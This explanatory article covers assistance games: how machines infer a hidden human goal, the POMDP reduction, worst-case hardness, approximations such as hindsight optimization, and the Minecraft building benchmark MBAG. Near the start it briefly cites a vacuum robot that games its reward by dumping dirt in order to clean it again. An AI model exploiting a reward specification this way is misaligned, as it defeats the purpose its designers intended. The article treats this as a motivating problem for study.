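# Can deep reinforcement learning learn to help people whose goals it cannot see?

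## Helping someone whose goal is hidden

An assistance problem is a decision problem in which a machine must help a person whose goal it does not observe. The machine has to work out what the person is probably after from what they do and may say, and act sensibly while it is still unsure. A kitchen robot faces this problem when someone starts taking flour and apples out of a cupboard, and so does a coding assistant with half a function to go on. Computer scientists have studied the problem formally since at least 2007, for most of that time in very small simulated worlds. Deep reinforcement learning, the family of methods behind programs that play Go and chess at a superhuman level, is the natural candidate for larger worlds, but it is much less clear how well it copes with a goal it cannot see.

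People could write the goal down as a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, but they are bad at this. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites the example of a vacuum robot rewarded for the act of cleaning up dirt, which earns the most by endlessly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, pointed out in an interview on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL that a reward function determines the right behaviour in every possible situation, and nobody who writes one has thought of every situation. In an assistance problem, the person doesn't write the reward function down, and the machine treats it as something it still has to find out.

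### States, rewards and beliefs

The basic model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the world is in some state s, which includes everything that affects what happens next. In a building game, the state would be the positions of all the blocks and the builder. The agent, or decision-maker, picks an action a. The world then moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A good policy produces a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over time, with later rewards usually multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay.

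Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trying actions, recording the rewards and shifting towards the actions that brought higher rewards. For a small problem, a table with one row per state is enough. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, so the policy can also give reasonable actions in new states that resemble those seen in training.

All of this assumes that the agent sees the state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent instead gets an observation that gives it some information about the state, as a doctor sees symptoms and not the disease. One observation is rarely enough, so the policy has to use the whole history of observations and actions. In principle, the agent can compress that history into a belief, a probability distribution over the possible hidden states, and still act optimally, because two histories that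 lead to the same belief have the same optimal action. An optimal POMDP policy will sometimes take an action to gain information. No curiosity bonus is needed, because better information leads to better actions later, and the return already includes the rewards from those actions.

Keeping an exact belief soon becomes impractical. A neural network with memory can instead read the history step by step and, if training goes well, form an internal summary that serves the same purpose.

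### The assistance game

An assistance game has two players, a human H and an assistant R (for "robot"), and the following parts:

- a set S of world states, which both players see;
- two sets of actions, A_H for the human and A_R for the assistant;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), which depend on what both players do;
- a set Θ of possible goals, of which one, θ, is the true one;
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players receive and which depends on the goal;
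- a starting distribution P₀(s, θ) and a discount factor γ.

The goal can be anything that determines the reward. In a building game, it may be the plan of a house. For a coding task, *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) suggests using the set of tests that the finished program should pass.

Play begins when chance draws a state and a goal from P₀. Both players know this distribution, but only the human sees the goal that came out. At each step both look at the state and act, each sees what the other did, and the world moves on. (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, use the same ingredients but let the human move first in each step and the assistant reply.) The human's policy π_H(a_H | s, θ) can depend on the goal. The assistant's policy π_R(a_R | h) can depend only on the history h of states and actions. Together the two policies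 have an expected joint return

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, a_H,ₜ, a_R,ₜ; θ) ],

where the expectation runs over goals, starting states and everything random that happens afterwards. For a given human policy, the assistant policy with the highest J is the best response.

The history h contains no rewards. An assistant that could observe the reward could infer the goal from it, which would make this a different problem. A training program that runs the game in simulation has access to the reward and uses it to adjust the policy, but the policy does not receive it as input.

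The shared reward can lead the human to teach and the assistant to learn, even though the definition requires neither. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a toy example in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1, and only the person knows θ. The person first makes two items in any mix. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A person who considers only the current move makes two staples and earns 1.02. The robot infers that staples are worth more, but can only guess by how much, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. A person who makes one of each gives up 0.02, but the robot can then infer that the two are worth nearly the same, so it makes 50 of each, worth 50.

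Two staples followed by 90 staples are worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51. These values are equal at θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the even mix is the best choice from there up to θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. An expert who ignored the robot would choose the mix only at exactly θ = 0.5.

So the person's best move depends on how the assistant will interpret it. Laidlaw and colleagues write the human policy as a function of only the state and the goal, which fits this badly. They say the simplification loses no generality, and cite the 2016 paper. But the corollary in that paper is weaker, because its optimal pair of policies depends on both the state and the assistant's belief. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac write the human's policy in that form too. The simpler version describes a person who pursues the goal without adapting to what the assistant has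 understood so far.

### From two players to one

Games are awkward for learning algorithms because each player's best policy depends on the other's. This difficulty goes away if the human follows one fixed policy π_H. The person then becomes part of the environment, reacting with known probabilities, and the game can be turned into a POMDP in four steps.

1. Put the goal into the state. The full state is now the pair (s, θ). The assistant sees s and not θ, and θ stays the same throughout.
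2. Keep only the assistant's actions, A_R.
3. Fold the human into the dynamics. When the assistant takes a_R in (s, θ), the person draws an action from π_H(· | s, θ) and the world then moves according to T. The probability of reaching s′ is therefore Σ π_H(a_H | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), summed over the human's actions a_H. The reward is the average of R over the same actions.
4. Define the observation. After each step the assistant sees the human's action and the new state.

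An assistant policy earns exactly J(π_H, π_R) in this one-player problem, so the policy that solves the POMDP is the best response to π_H. Laidlaw and colleagues call the construction an assistance POMDP and credit the equivalence to *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Shah and co-authors. If the person does react to the assistant's belief, or to anything else in the past, the state must also include that, which makes it larger, but the argument still holds.

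This is the key step for deep reinforcement learning because it lets any POMDP algorithm be used for assistance. However, POMDPs are hard to solve exactly. The approach also makes the demanding assumption that someone can supply π_H, a rule for how people with each possible goal behave.

An earlier reduction by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues does not hold the human fixed. They imagine a coordinator who chooses both players' policies before the human sees θ, and prove that the coordinator's problem is a POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of world state and goal. Its solution is the best that a human and a robot could do with perfect coordination. But the reduction assumes that one can program both players, which they concede is "clearly infeasible in reality". People have their own habits, so nearly all experiments use the version with a fixed human.

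### What an action reveals

In an assistance POMDP the only thing the assistant cannot see is the goal, so its belief b is a distribution over Θ. When the human takes action a in state s, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π_H(a | s, θ).

The new probability of each goal is its old probability multiplied by the probability that a person with that goal would have done this, rescaled so that the results add up to 1. The movement of the blocks afterwards adds no information about the goal, because only the person's choices depend on θ and T does not.

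Say a person is building either a tower or a wall, and the assistant starts with probability 0.5 for each. The person puts one block on top of another. Someone who wants a tower does this with probability 0.8, and someone who wants a wall does it with probability 0.3. Multiplying each starting probability by its likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the tower and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the wall, so the new probability of a tower is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or about 0.73. A second block on top, with the same likelihoods, raises it to about 0.88.

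This update depends on the 0.8 and the 0.3, which come from the assistant's model of the human. If the model had given both kinds of builder the same probability of stacking, the assistant would have learned nothing from the action. If the two numbers had been reversed, its belief would have moved towards the wall.

Even a correct model of how people work towards their goals may not be enough. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an example with two stacked blocks and two possible target shapes. For the first shape, the only good next move is to place a block at the side. For the second, placing a block at the side or on top is equally good. A perfectly rational person who wants the first shape always chooses the side, while one who wants the second does so half the time. If the assistant initially assigns probability b to the first shape, seeing a block placed at the side raises that probability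 to 2b/(1 + b). When b is 0.25, it rises only to 0.4, so the assistant still considers the second shape more likely and completes it. A block on top would only strengthen the mistaken belief. Whenever b starts below one third, the person has no move that gets the first shape built. The assistant in this example assumes that people act as though they were alone. They propose an assistant that expects people to choose moves partly for their value as signals, and so would treat the block at the side as stronger evidence for the first shape.

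### One module or two

The more familiar way to pursue a goal that nobody has written down is to infer it first. Shah calls this design reward learning and describes it as two modules, one that infers what the human wants and one that acts to achieve it. A standard example is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from recorded behaviour. The human demonstrates a whole task in one episode, and the robot acts in a later one without the human. The first module may output a probability distribution over goals rather than a single guess, but the design is still reward learning because the second module plans as though it will receive no more information about the goal.

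An assistant that solves the assistance POMDP learns about θ and helps the human within a single plan. It learns about θ when doing so helps it get a higher return, rather than as a separate objective. Shah's dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, makes the same point about a robot that must maximize a reward only the human knows. He and his co-authors claim three advantages for the integrated design, the first being that the assistant can make plans that depend on answers it has not yet received.

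In one example, Alice is at the office, where the robot cannot reach her, and she wants a pie when she gets home. The robot does not know whether she would like apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not from the paper, that the three fillings are equally likely, the right pie is worth 9, a wrong one is worth 0, and each hour Alice waits after coming home subtracts 1 from the value. The crust takes two hours and the filling one, and the robot has at least three hours before she arrives. If it guesses and bakes the whole pie, the pie is ready on time but right only one time in three, for an expected value of 3. If it waits to ask her before starting, the pie is certainly right but three hours late, for a value of 6. If it makes the crust, waits to ask her, and then adds the filling, the pie is right and only one hour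 late, for a value of 8.

Reward learning cannot express the plan worth 8. It can learn first and then act, which is worth 6, or act on the information it has, which is worth 3. Shah and his co-authors also included a variant that alternates between the modules, with a few steps of learning and then a few of acting, because people kept suggesting it, but he says it does not work. The pie example suggests that this is because the acting module does not account for a later answer. It assigns 3 to a finished pie with a guessed filling and 0 to a bare crust, so it finishes the pie instead of stopping after the crust.

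*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies a general form of this situation, in which the human reveals the complete reward function later and the agent can learn nothing about it until then. In the meantime, the best behaviour balances expected reward now against the ability to do well under a range of possible reward functions later, and making the crust does well on both.

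The next advantage of an integrated assistant is that it asks a question only if the answer could change something it is likely to do. Reward learning can ask questions too, but the module that chooses them is designed only to pin down θ, and almost anything about a person bears on θ. Shah imagines a household robot that first asks when its owner likes to have dinner, then what colour the house should be if it ever needed painting, and eventually where the owner would like to hide if aliens came from Mars. An integrated assistant also weighs the value of an answer against the reward lost by asking. In the pie example, suppose the odds are less even and the robot already gives apple a probability p. Baking an apple pie straight away is worth 9p, against 8 for making the crust and asking, so above p = 8/9 the robot should bake without asking Alice.

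Finally, the integrated assistant can learn from what people do anyway and help within the same episode. In Shah's example, a robot loading the dishwasher notices someone gathering the ingredients for a pie and gets out the mixing bowl and egg beater. A reward learner could help like this only the next time, after watching someone make a whole pie. Shah says that to help the first time, the robot needs a fair idea of how kitchens work and what people in them tend to want. In the formal terms above, it needs a good prior and a good π_H.

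Shah and his co-authors also show that reward learning is equivalent to a restricted kind of assistance, in which all the communication comes before any action. The best of all plans cannot be worse than the best of some of them, so optimal assistance is at least as good as optimal reward learning. But Shah acknowledges that they work out the mathematics and ask whether the optimal agent is the one we want, and leave aside how to obtain it. A badly trained integrated assistant could easily do worse than a decent pair of modules.

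He also separates what a system does from how people train it. Training on human feedback, such as people's ratings of a system's behaviour, can in principle produce either kind, but the usual practice favours one. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that chatbots trained to produce highly rated single responses have little incentive to ask a clarifying question, because a question seldom looks like the best single response.

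### How the question arose

In the 2007 conference paper *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues modelled assistance as an "assistant POMDP" whose hidden state is the person's goal. They had in mind software that organizes tasks for office workers or helps people with dementia through the day. In the 2014 journal version, Fern and colleagues called the general class hidden-goal MDPs and proved that optimal actions are hard to compute even when the dynamics are deterministic. These models treat the person as part of the environment, much as the four-step reduction above does.

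*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats the person as a player in a game with the robot, so it can ask how a human should behave towards a robot that is learning. Its experiment tested this on a small grid. A simulated human steered for the first half of the time while the robot watched, and then the robot started from a random square and acted on the reward it had inferred. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did better after demonstrations chosen to be instructive than after demonstrations that collected the most reward. The reward-collecting demonstrator walked straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that spot was. The instructive demonstrator also visited the other good areas. The experiment involved no real people or neural networks, and the robot learned and acted in separate phases.

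In 2019, Shah wrote that assistance games were "extremely intractable to solve". He thought deep reinforcement learning could be scaled up to the whole game only if the environment was not very complex strategically, because it has trouble learning a person's preferences and learning to coordinate with that person at the same time. He suggested working on the two problems separately. Most researchers already studied preference learning without a partner to coordinate with. He and his colleagues had just studied coordination alone, using a cooking game in which the agent knows the reward.

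The 2020 paper, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that December, was not an attempt to overcome this. Shah describes it as an explanation of why he liked the existing models. When asked whether he would take the work further, he said that somebody could look for algorithms that directly optimize the mathematics in the paper, but that this seemed a less valuable use of his own time.

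Others took it up slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues count only a handful of earlier experiments, most with around ten possible goals or fewer, on small two-dimensional grids where the human wants something like lemons or gemstones. Their game, in which the goal is a Minecraft house, has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. On the theoretical side, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues claim, in the 2026 conference paper *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version in which the same two players meet repeatedly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of games that an assistant can solve exactly because a single human action reveals the goal. Outside that class, they write, planning with a belief over goals still takes too much computation to do while the person waits.

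## How hard the problem is to solve exactly

An exact solution has to specify what the assistant does after every possible history, and the number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of steps. Each plan is a tree, with an action to take now and a further plan for each action the human might take next. If both players have three actions, a three-step plan contains 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 decisions, so there are 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, different plans. For four steps there are about 10¹⁹.

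Beliefs make this more manageable. In a given world state, a plan σ has an expected return α_σ(θ) for each goal θ, and its value under a belief b is the weighted average Σ b(θ) · α_σ(θ). Value iteration, the textbook exact method for POMDPs, works backwards from the last step, building longer plans out of shorter ones and keeping only those that are best for at least one belief. This can remove most of the plans, but a great many may remain, and each needs a separate number for every goal. The Minecraft game has 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, so no computer could store even one belief as a list of probabilities.

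### The worst case

*A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) showed that assistance is no easier than other POMDPs in the worst case, even though only the goal is hidden and it never changes. For hidden-goal problems with a limited number of steps, deciding whether any assistant policy reaches a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, even if the world itself is deterministic.

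PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, so a fast algorithm for one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PSPACE. That includes every problem in the better-known class NP, such as many scheduling and routing puzzles. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and few computer scientists think one exists. Every known exact method takes exponentially long on some hidden-goal problems.

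The proof turns a logical statement into an assistance problem. An example is the statement "for every x there is a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)". The human's secret goal is one of the two bracketed clauses, picked at random. The human sets x by tossing a coin, the assistant then sets y, and both get a reward of 1 if the secret clause is true. The assistant doesn't know which clause was picked, so it can only be sure of the reward by making both true, which it does by setting y to the opposite of x. In longer statements, the players take turns setting many variables. A policy that always earns the reward exists exactly when the statement is true, and deciding whether such statements are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

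The problem's hardness depends on the human's random choices. Fern and colleagues point out that the same question is only NP-complete for an ordinary POMDP with deterministic dynamics. In a hidden-goal problem, the human's policy can be random even when the dynamics are deterministic.

They also call the problems built in this proof "pathological", because the human's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. People usually reveal what they want by working towards it. So the theorem rules out a fast method that works for every hidden-goal problem, but it doesn't show that helping in a typical kitchen or office is that hard.

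### When guessing the next move is enough

Fern and Tadepalli then looked for a restricted class of problems closer to everyday assistance. In a helper-action problem, each human action has a matching helper action. In their doorman game, for example, a person crosses a grid of rooms to fetch something, and the assistant can open one door before each move. If the person is happy to go that way, they go through and the assistant earns a reward of 1. Otherwise, they open another door themselves and lose nothing. The model assumes that people are competent on their own, accept useful help, and are not harmed by wrong help.

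Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete if the environment is random. But a simple rule that involves no planning ahead does well. The assistant discards every goal the person's actions have ruled out, keeps the others at their original relative probabilities, and offers the help that suits the largest share of them.

An assistant that knew the goal would never have an offer refused, so the regret of the simple rule is its number of refusals. Each refusal at least halves the total probability of the goals that remain. The rule offers the action that suits the largest share of this probability. If that share is at least half, a refusal rules out all the goals in it. If it is less than half, the action the person takes instead also suits less than half, and only the goals that action suits remain. A goal with starting probability p can therefore cause at most log₂(1/p) refusals, and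 the average number of refusals is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, −Σ p log₂ p.

With eight equally likely goals, that is three refusals, even if the task has a hundred steps. Fern and Tadepalli also construct a problem in which every policy has an expected regret of at least half the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals, so no policy could have a much better general guarantee. The guarantee is less useful with very many goals. For 10⁴⁰⁰ equally likely goals, it allows about 1,329 refusals, which may be more than the task has steps.

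The rule is exactly optimal when the person has only one acceptable action in each state for each goal. The person will then do the same thing whatever the assistant offers, so an offer can't change what the assistant learns. When several actions are acceptable, an offer can steer the person towards one of them, and the assistant may benefit from considering which would reveal more about the goal.

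### Acting as if the goal were about to be revealed

Many assistants can do harm, by using up an ingredient or moving a robot arm the wrong way. A more general short-sighted rule scores each action by its average value over the possible goals:

Q(b, a) = Σ b(θ) · Q_θ(a).

Here Q_θ(a) is the expected return from taking action a now and then helping perfectly with goal θ. Computing it requires solving an ordinary MDP for each goal, which is much easier than solving the POMDP. Researchers call this approximation QMDP or hindsight optimization. It amounts to assuming that all uncertainty will disappear after the current action, so it overestimates how well the assistant can do.

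*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) applies hindsight optimization to robots that work on a task alongside a person. In one experiment, people steered a robot arm with a joystick to pick up a bite of food from a plate. The usual approach is to predict which bite the person wants and help only once that prediction is certain enough. With this approach, the task took 29.4 seconds on average, and the robot assisted for only 31 per cent of the time. Hindsight optimization can help earlier, because turning the fork and moving it towards the plate is useful for every bite. People reached their goals faster with it and used the joystick less. In a gift-wrapping task, people also spent less time idle or colliding with the robot, although the results for total completion time were mixed.

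The weakness of the method is that it never deliberately gathers information. Suppose a person wants either tea or coffee, with probability 0.5 each, and gives no further clues. The right drink is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. Waiting one step costs 1. Asking also takes a step and annoys the person slightly, so it costs 1.5. The best policy is to ask and then serve the right drink, which is worth 8.5. Hindsight optimization scores the options differently:

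| Action now | If the goal is tea | If the goal is coffee | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make tea | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Make coffee | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Ask | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Wait | 9 | 9 | 9 |

So the assistant waits. Nothing changes, so the scores are the same at the next step and it waits again, never serving a drink. If one drink had a probability above 0.9, the assistant would make it straight away, but it would never ask a question, whatever the probabilities. An assistant that already knows the goal gains nothing from an answer, so in both columns asking has the same effect as waiting but scores lower.

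Javdani and colleagues argue that this matters little in their setting. The person constantly moves the joystick, so the robot gets information without asking for it, and earlier studies suggest people get frustrated when a machine treats them as a source of answers. The method is also fast enough to update the robot's motion 50 times a second.

Fern and colleagues measured how much is lost by not looking ahead. In the doorman game, two versions of the short-sighted rule saved twelve graduate students 55 and 51 per cent of their door-opening actions. With simulated people, the rule saved 54 per cent and took 0.03 seconds per action. Adding a search three steps deep raised the saving to 62 per cent but took 2.6 seconds per action. In a cooking game with eight recipes, the saving was 65 per cent with the best search and 64 per cent without it. The search had an unrealistic advantage, because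 it used an exact model of how the simulated people chose their actions.

This is a problem for using such games as benchmarks. An assistant could get close to the best score in the cooking game by inferring the recipe, without planning for what it might learn later. The score would then measure goal inference but reveal little about planning under uncertainty. Comparing the assistant with one that knows the goal doesn't show whether such planning matters, because even a perfect planner can't avoid some wrong guesses when the goal is hidden. Comparing a short-sighted assistant with one that looks ahead is more informative, because if the two score the same, the task does not test planning under uncertainty.

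### Using what the human knows

The methods so far hold the human's policy fixed. If the human also adapts to the assistant, one can use the older reduction by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a coordinator chooses both policies. At each step, the coordinator must choose an action for the robot and a rule that gives the human an action for every possible goal. This leaves too many options, because the number of combinations, |A_H|^|Θ| · |A_R|, grows exponentially with the number of goals.

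Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove this factor. Their method relies on the fact that the human knows the goal and so has no uncertainty to plan for. Value iteration works backwards, so when it evaluates a robot plan, it has already worked out how the robot will respond to each human action. For each goal, one can then simply calculate the human's best action and ignore the rest. The value of a robot plan σ that starts with action a_R becomes

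α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · max over a_H of Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) · α_v(a_H)(s′),

where s now includes the goal, the sum runs over next states s′, and v(a_H) is the robot's plan after it sees a_H. Only the |A_R| robot actions are left to choose from, and Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal.

They tested this on a game in which a person and a robot prepare ingredients together and only the person knows the recipe. With two ingredients and the option to do nothing, each player has three actions. The times to find the optimal robot policy were:

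| Recipes | Coordinator's choices per step | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

With a third ingredient, the standard method did not finish within two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. Six recipes are still very few, though. The modified method doesn't search over the human's decision rules, but the number of robot plans still grows quickly with the number of steps. For larger games, Malik and colleagues used the same idea in approximate methods such as Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations instead of listing them all.

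In the optimal solutions, the person's actions teach the robot what they want. In one game, a sandwich needs meat and bread, and soup needs meat, bread and tomatoes. The robot starts with the meat. A person who wants soup makes tomatoes straight away, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Doing nothing would waste a turn for someone working alone, but here it lets the robot infer that the person doesn't want soup. This pair always made the right dish, but when the person acted as if alone, the pair failed up to half the time.

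The method doesn't need a perfectly rational human. The maximum can be replaced with an average over the human's likely actions, as long as the probability of each action depends on how good it is given the robot's plan. Whether people teach at all matters more. In a test with four recipes, the human and robot succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time when the simulated human taught, but only about 70 per cent when the human was rational but didn't teach, and about 40 per cent when that human also made mistakes. Malik and colleagues found some signs of teaching in real people, but describe that study as very preliminary.

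### Learning a code over many rounds

Malik and colleagues compute both policies before play begins, whereas Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study two players who have to learn to work together over T rounds. In each round the human sees a goal θₜ, which may differ from round to round, and takes one action. The assistant sees that action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. A human policy maps goals to actions, and an assistant policy maps human actions to responses, so together they form a kind of code.

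Assistance regret compares the players' total reward with a fraction α of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same goals:

R = α · max Σₜ r(π_H, π_A; θₜ) − Σₜ r(π_H,ₜ, π_A,ₜ; θₜ).

The maximum is over all pairs of policies, and the second sum is the reward that the players actually earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both players. With α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, the regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero roughly as T^(−1/4), and in the long run the players earn at least about 63 per cent of what the best pair would. Halving the shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on a way to signal changes of policy, the regret grows only as √T, and halving the shortfall takes about four times as many rounds.

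The fraction 1 − 1/e comes from the difficulty of choosing a good code. If the human has k buttons and the assistant has a long list of possible responses, each of which satisfies some goals, the players must assign a response to each button so that the k responses together satisfy as many goals as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem. Repeatedly adding the response that satisfies the most new goals achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, and guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this to show that no efficient learning algorithm can keep regret low for a larger α, unless randomized algorithms can quickly solve every problem in NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

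Several assumptions separate this result from training one assistant against a fixed human model. The human also runs a prescribed learning algorithm, which plans for both players and changes its plan rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The assistant sees the reward after each round. This would reveal a fixed goal, but it is much less of a problem when the goal may change in the next round. The goals can't depend on how the players have acted. The running time grows polynomially with the number of goals, so the algorithm is efficient for a thousand goals but useless for 10⁴⁰⁰.

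If the human's policy is fixed, the one-round game is easy. For each human action, the assistant updates its belief with Bayes' rule and picks the response with the highest expected reward. The limit of 1 − 1/e comes from having to choose both halves of the code, so it doesn't apply to an assistant trained with a fixed human model. Such an assistant's problem is hard because it must act over many steps towards one hidden goal, as in Fern and Tadepalli's theorem. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave such long interactions to future work.

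## How a test environment hides a goal

An experiment's environment determines whether it runs into this difficulty. The designer has to decide how many goals there are and what they have in common, what each player sees, how much the human's actions reveal, and how much an assistant can usefully do before it knows the goal. The wrong choices make the problem trivial or impossible.

### Ten goals on a grid

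Most of the early grid experiments had so few goals that an assistant could treat each one separately. For example, if a person on an 8×8 grid is heading for one of ten objects, the person and the assistant can stand in 64 × 64 = 4,096 combinations of squares, which makes 40,960 combinations of positions and goal. A laptop can quickly work out the best way to help with each goal and store the results in a table. The assistant's belief about the person's goal is a list of ten probabilities, one for each object.

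Uncertainty about the person's goal doesn't last long. If the true goal starts with a probability of 0.1, and each step the person takes is four times as likely under it as under any other goal, its probability rises to 0.64 after two steps and 0.97 after four. An assistant can wait that long, look up the best action for the most likely goal, and lose very little.

A neural network could do much the same by learning ten routines and how to choose between them. Training can cover all ten goals, so a good score is no evidence that the assistant could help with a new one. Small games are still useful for checking an algorithm, because researchers can compute the optimal policy, as Malik and colleagues did for their recipes, and measure how far a learned policy falls short of it.

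### A house in Minecraft

Minecraft is a video game in which players build things out of cubic blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues designed the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, or MBAG, around three requirements. The goals should be complex but structured, as human preferences are. There should be various ways to help, some of which need much more knowledge of the goal than others. And a university laboratory should be able to afford to train assistants in it, so they wrote their own simulator, which runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft and can connect to the real game when a person wants to play.

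The world is a grid of 11×10×10 locations, or 1,100 in all. Each contains one of ten block types, including air. At each step a player can do nothing, move in one of six directions, break a block, or place a block of a chosen type at a chosen location. An episode lasts up to 1,500 steps.

Laidlaw and colleagues count over 20,000 actions. Doing nothing, moving, breaking a block at any of 1,100 locations and placing any of ten block types at each add up to only 12,107. The larger figure seems to include another 11,000 actions for giving blocks to the other player, which belong to a version of the game where blocks are scarce. Most actions are impossible at any given moment, because players have a limited reach and can't break air.

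Both players see every block, where the other player is, and who last changed each location. Only the human sees the goal, which is the finished house. Real people see it as a transparent blueprint over the game, while a simulated human receives the goal's block type at each location as an extra input. The players can't talk to each other, so the assistant can learn about this particular house only from what happens as they build it. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm, easily builds a house when it can see the goal, but it struggles to help the human when the goal is hidden.

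The houses come from CraftAssist, a dataset of houses that study participants built however they liked. MBAG needs a gap of one block on every side, so a house can measure at most 9×8×8. Many of the originals are larger, and Laidlaw and colleagues shrink those that are up to twice the permitted size. They test the assistant on houses it did not see in training.

*AssistanceZero: Scalably Solving Assistance Games* puts the number of possible goals at about 10⁴⁰⁰ but does not show how that figure was calculated. The building space has 9 × 8 × 8 = 576 locations, and filling each with any of ten block types gives 10⁵⁷⁶ arrangements, nearly all of them random jumbles of blocks. A free choice at 400 locations would give 10⁴⁰⁰. Both figures count what people could build, but each episode draws its goal from a finite collection of recorded houses. An assistant tested on its training houses could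 in principle succeed by recognizing which one it was looking at. The separate test set prevents this, regardless of how many houses are possible.

A large number of goals doesn't make a good test by itself. If every location were filled independently and at random with one of the ten types, there would be 10⁵⁷⁶ equally likely goals, far more than in MBAG, but the game would be easy to solve. The assistant could learn nothing about one location from a block in another, so it could do no better than stand still. Real houses have level walls, matching corners and roofs that continue the way they started. This structure lets an assistant infer a lot from a few blocks.

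### Scoring a block

The reward in MBAG is the fall in edit distance. The edit distance d(s, θ) is the smallest number of placing and breaking actions that would turn the current state s into the goal θ. If a step leads from s to s′, the reward is

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ).

At a single location, this works out as follows:

| There now | In the goal | Action | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
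|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | Stone | Place stone | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Air | Stone | Place wood | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Wood | Stone | Break wood | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Air | Air | Place stone | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stone | Stone | Break stone | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A wooden block where stone belongs has a distance of 2, because someone has to break it before placing the stone. Moving and waiting earn 0. Both players act in every step and each receives the total reward, so two correct blocks placed in the same step earn each player 2.

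The formula printed in the paper has the two distances reversed, which would give −1 for a correct block. According to the accompanying text, correct actions earn +1 and incorrect ones −1, so the printed sign must be a mistake. According to an appendix, a block of the wrong type earns 0. That does not fit the definition of edit distance, and the instructions for the released code, *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, refer to folders of recorded games with "place_wrong_reward_-1" in their names, so the experiments probably used −1.

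Suppose the assistant believes there is a probability p that a location should contain stone. Placing stone there has an expected immediate reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is better than doing nothing only if p is above one half. To make this judgement, the assistant needs only a probability for each block type at each location, which is 11,000 numbers, rather than one for each of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The hard part is updating these probabilities, because one action by the human can change them at many other locations.

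Without discounting, the rewards over an episode add up to the edit distance at the start minus the edit distance at the end. A wrong block that somebody later breaks therefore gets a reward of −1 and then +1, which sum to zero. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Laidlaw and colleagues use, a mistake that stands for ten steps lowers the total by 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.4. If the human has to break the block, the reward does not count that extra action. A person who finishes the house alone earns the same undiscounted total as one who had help, which is one reason Laidlaw and colleagues report the number of human actions separately.

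### Helping before the house is clear

The assistant can do some jobs while knowing very little about the house. In one of the videos that Laidlaw and colleagues published, a person marks the outline of a foundation, and the assistant starts digging out the blocks inside it. It needs only the outline, since those blocks have to be removed whatever the person plans to build on top.

Other jobs require more information about the goal. To continue a roof, the assistant has to know its slope and material, which the first few blocks usually show. The height of a wall is harder to guess before the wall is finished. In another video, the assistant builds the stone walls one block too high. The person breaks one block from the top, and the assistant then helps break the rest of the row. One correction is enough because walls are usually level.

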